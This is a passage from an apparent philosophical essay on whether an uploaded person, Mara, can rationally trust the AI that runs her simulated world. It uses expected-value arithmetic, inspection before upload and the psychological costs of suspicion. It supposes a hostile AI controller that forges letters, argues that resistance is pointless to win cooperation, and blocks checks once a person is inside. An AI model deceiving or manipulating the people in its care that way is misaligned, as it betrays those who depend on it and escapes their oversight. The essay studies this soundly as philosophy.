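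However, the table leaves out a hostile controller whose power has gaps. For example, it might need her consent, or an inspector might one day ask her what she has noticed. Suppose that under a good controller her life is worth 10 if she relaxes and 8 if she stays alert. Under a hostile controller with total power, it is worth −100 either way. Under a hostile controller with gaps in its power, it is worth −100 if she relaxes and −60 if she stays alert. If she gives these three cases probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the expected loss from staying alert is 1.6 (0.8 × 2) and the expected gain is 2 (0.05 × 40), so she should stay alert even though it has only a 5 per cent chance of helping.

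She can also learn something from who makes the argument. A hostile controller with total power and no use for her consent would not need to persuade her of anything. If the controller itself tells her that she may as well cooperate because resistance is pointless, her cooperation is probably worth something to it. A good controller might ask for her consent out of respect, but this would be an odd argument for it to use.

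The argument also gives Mara no reason to believe that the controller is good. In another of Wright's examples, an insurance company offers an airline passenger free accident cover. He loses nothing by accepting it, and he can accept it without expecting the plane to crash. Likewise, Crusoe may eat the fruit and still be terrified. Wright adds that people can't just decide to believe things. A rational person who is undecided about an assumption can act on it, but can't sincerely form the beliefs that would follow if it were true. Wright still hoped that reasoning like Crusoe's might support trust in some very basic assumptions, such as that nature will remain regular. Moretti, in *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory*, doubts that it can.

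This matters if other people ask Mara for advice. Suppose her sister writes to ask whether to be uploaded too. Mara may live happily as if the controller were good, but to be honest she has to reply that she doesn't know whether it is. Mara's argument also doesn't apply to her sister, who is still outside and can refuse.

### The choice before handing over control

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a patient in 2048 who has a few days to live. Two years earlier, the patient signed a contract with a company called AfterMath, which will scan the patient shortly after death, destroying the body, and run the resulting upload in a simulated world. Müller uses the story to ask whether the patient will really wake up there, but the patient also has reason to ask who will run the simulation.

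Suppose a healthy person makes this choice. She values carrying on as she is at 0, life under a good controller at 100, and life under a bad one at −1,000. If *p* is the probability that the controller is good, accepting is worth

100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)

This is greater than 0 only if *p* is above 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 91 per cent. More generally, if G is the gain from a good controller, L the loss from a bad one and D the value of declining, she should accept when

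*p* > (D + L) ÷ (G + L)

Refusing to trust the AI leaves a dying person worse off than a healthy one, so a dying person can reasonably trust it with less confidence that its intentions are good. How much less depends on how much harm the AI could do if its intentions were bad.

| If she declines, she | Threshold if a bad controller costs 1,000 | Threshold if it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on in good health (0) | 91% | 99% |
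| Dies soon, which she values at −300 | 64% | 96% |
| Dies soon, which she values at −600 | 36% | 93% |

A dying person has little to lose by trusting a controller if the worst it could do is little worse than death. But a controller that runs her mind could keep her alive for a very long time in conditions she would have died to avoid. If she takes that possibility seriously, she needs nearly as much confidence in the controller as a healthy person does.

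Müller argues that no outside observer can find out whether the patient will wake up, because the upload would say yes either way. A dying patient who cares only about her own future can largely ignore this. If the scan doesn't preserve her, she would have died anyway, so her threshold doesn't change. The risk matters more to a healthy person, because the scan would destroy a body that still works. If she values death at −300 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she won't wake up, her threshold rises from 91 to 94 per cent. At 50 per cent, she should refuse even a controller she knows is good.

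Checking the controller first can be very valuable. Suppose both people think the controller is 80 per cent likely to be good, and an inspection would detect 70 per cent of bad controllers and never flag a good one. Both value a bad controller at −1,000, and the patient values death at −300. Without an inspection, the healthy person should decline. A clean report would raise her confidence that the controller is good to 93 per cent, just enough for her to accept. Being able to inspect first is worth 20 to her on average.

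Without an inspection, the dying patient would accept, with an expected value of −120. An inspection improves this to −22, because she can decline if the controller fails it. The inspection is therefore worth 98 to her, nearly five times as much as to the healthy person. She should wait for the result unless her chance of dying first is more than about 35 per cent.

The same inspection may be useless a week after she enters. If she can't leave or resist, a bad report won't help her, and it would have to reach her through the controller. Before the scan, she can question the inspectors face to face and agree on secret numbers with her sister. She can also insist on a host that keeps her mind on a separate sealed computer, and arrange for another host to take her if she wants to move. Once she is inside, the controller may be able to refuse all of these.

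Mara was close to death when she agreed to be scanned, so her threshold for trust was probably lower than a healthy person's. She may have made the right choice given what she knew and still have ended up with a bad controller.

### What distrust costs

Distrust has drawbacks even when it is justified. Nguyen describes how another driver once swerved across a narrow road and hit his car head-on. Afterwards, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver's intentions and depended on other drivers just as much, but he could not stop worrying about them.

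*Baier's Hume*, a chapter on Baier's moral philosophy, reports that she thought trust could go wrong in two opposite ways. People can trust so little that they are constantly watching and testing, or so much that they are afraid to check anything in case they give offence. Mara might test every letter for forgery, or she might never ask about a letter because the controller has been so kind.

The psychiatrist Joel Gold and his brother Ian, a philosopher, published a more extreme set of cases in 2012. Their patients believed their lives were secretly television programmes, and many compared themselves to the hero of *The Truman Show* (1998), a film about a man whose town is a set full of actors. One patient travelled to New York to find out whether the attacks of September 2001 had happened or were part of his show's plot. Another expected to escape the show by meeting a former girlfriend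 at the top of the Statue of Liberty. A third worked on a reality programme and came to believe he was its secret subject.

If a man thinks that everyone around him is acting, nobody can easily reassure him, because he takes his mother's concern for a performance, and his doctor's too. He loses the comfort of their company even though they are real and love him, much as Dick's frozen passenger loses the real planet.

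These reports are limited evidence about what suspicion would do to Mara. The patients had psychotic illnesses, which can cause great distress whatever a person believes, and the Golds heard about these patients because they needed treatment. Their suspicions were also much less plausible than hers. A television company would have to hire thousands of actors and keep them quiet for years to stage a man's life in Manhattan. Mara already knows that an AI produces her town, so she needs no conspiracy to explain a false neighbour.

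But if suspicion affected her as it affected those patients, she would lose far more than the 2 points assumed for staying alert. Suppose it reduced the value of her life under a good controller from 10 to 3. By staying alert, she would then lose 5.6 points on average and still save only 2, so she would do better to relax.

Mara could avoid most of this loss by checking rarely. If one week of checking a year lost her only 0.1 under a good controller and gained her 5 under a hostile one with gaps in its power, the average loss would be 0.08 and the average gain 0.25. The best week would be the one when she expects her sister's numbers, because that check depends on something the controller can't easily forge. Nguyen's kind of trust allows this, since a person can decide when to ask questions and stop asking in between. For the other 51 weeks she could leave the question alone, unless something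 as serious as a forged letter gave her a reason to reopen it.
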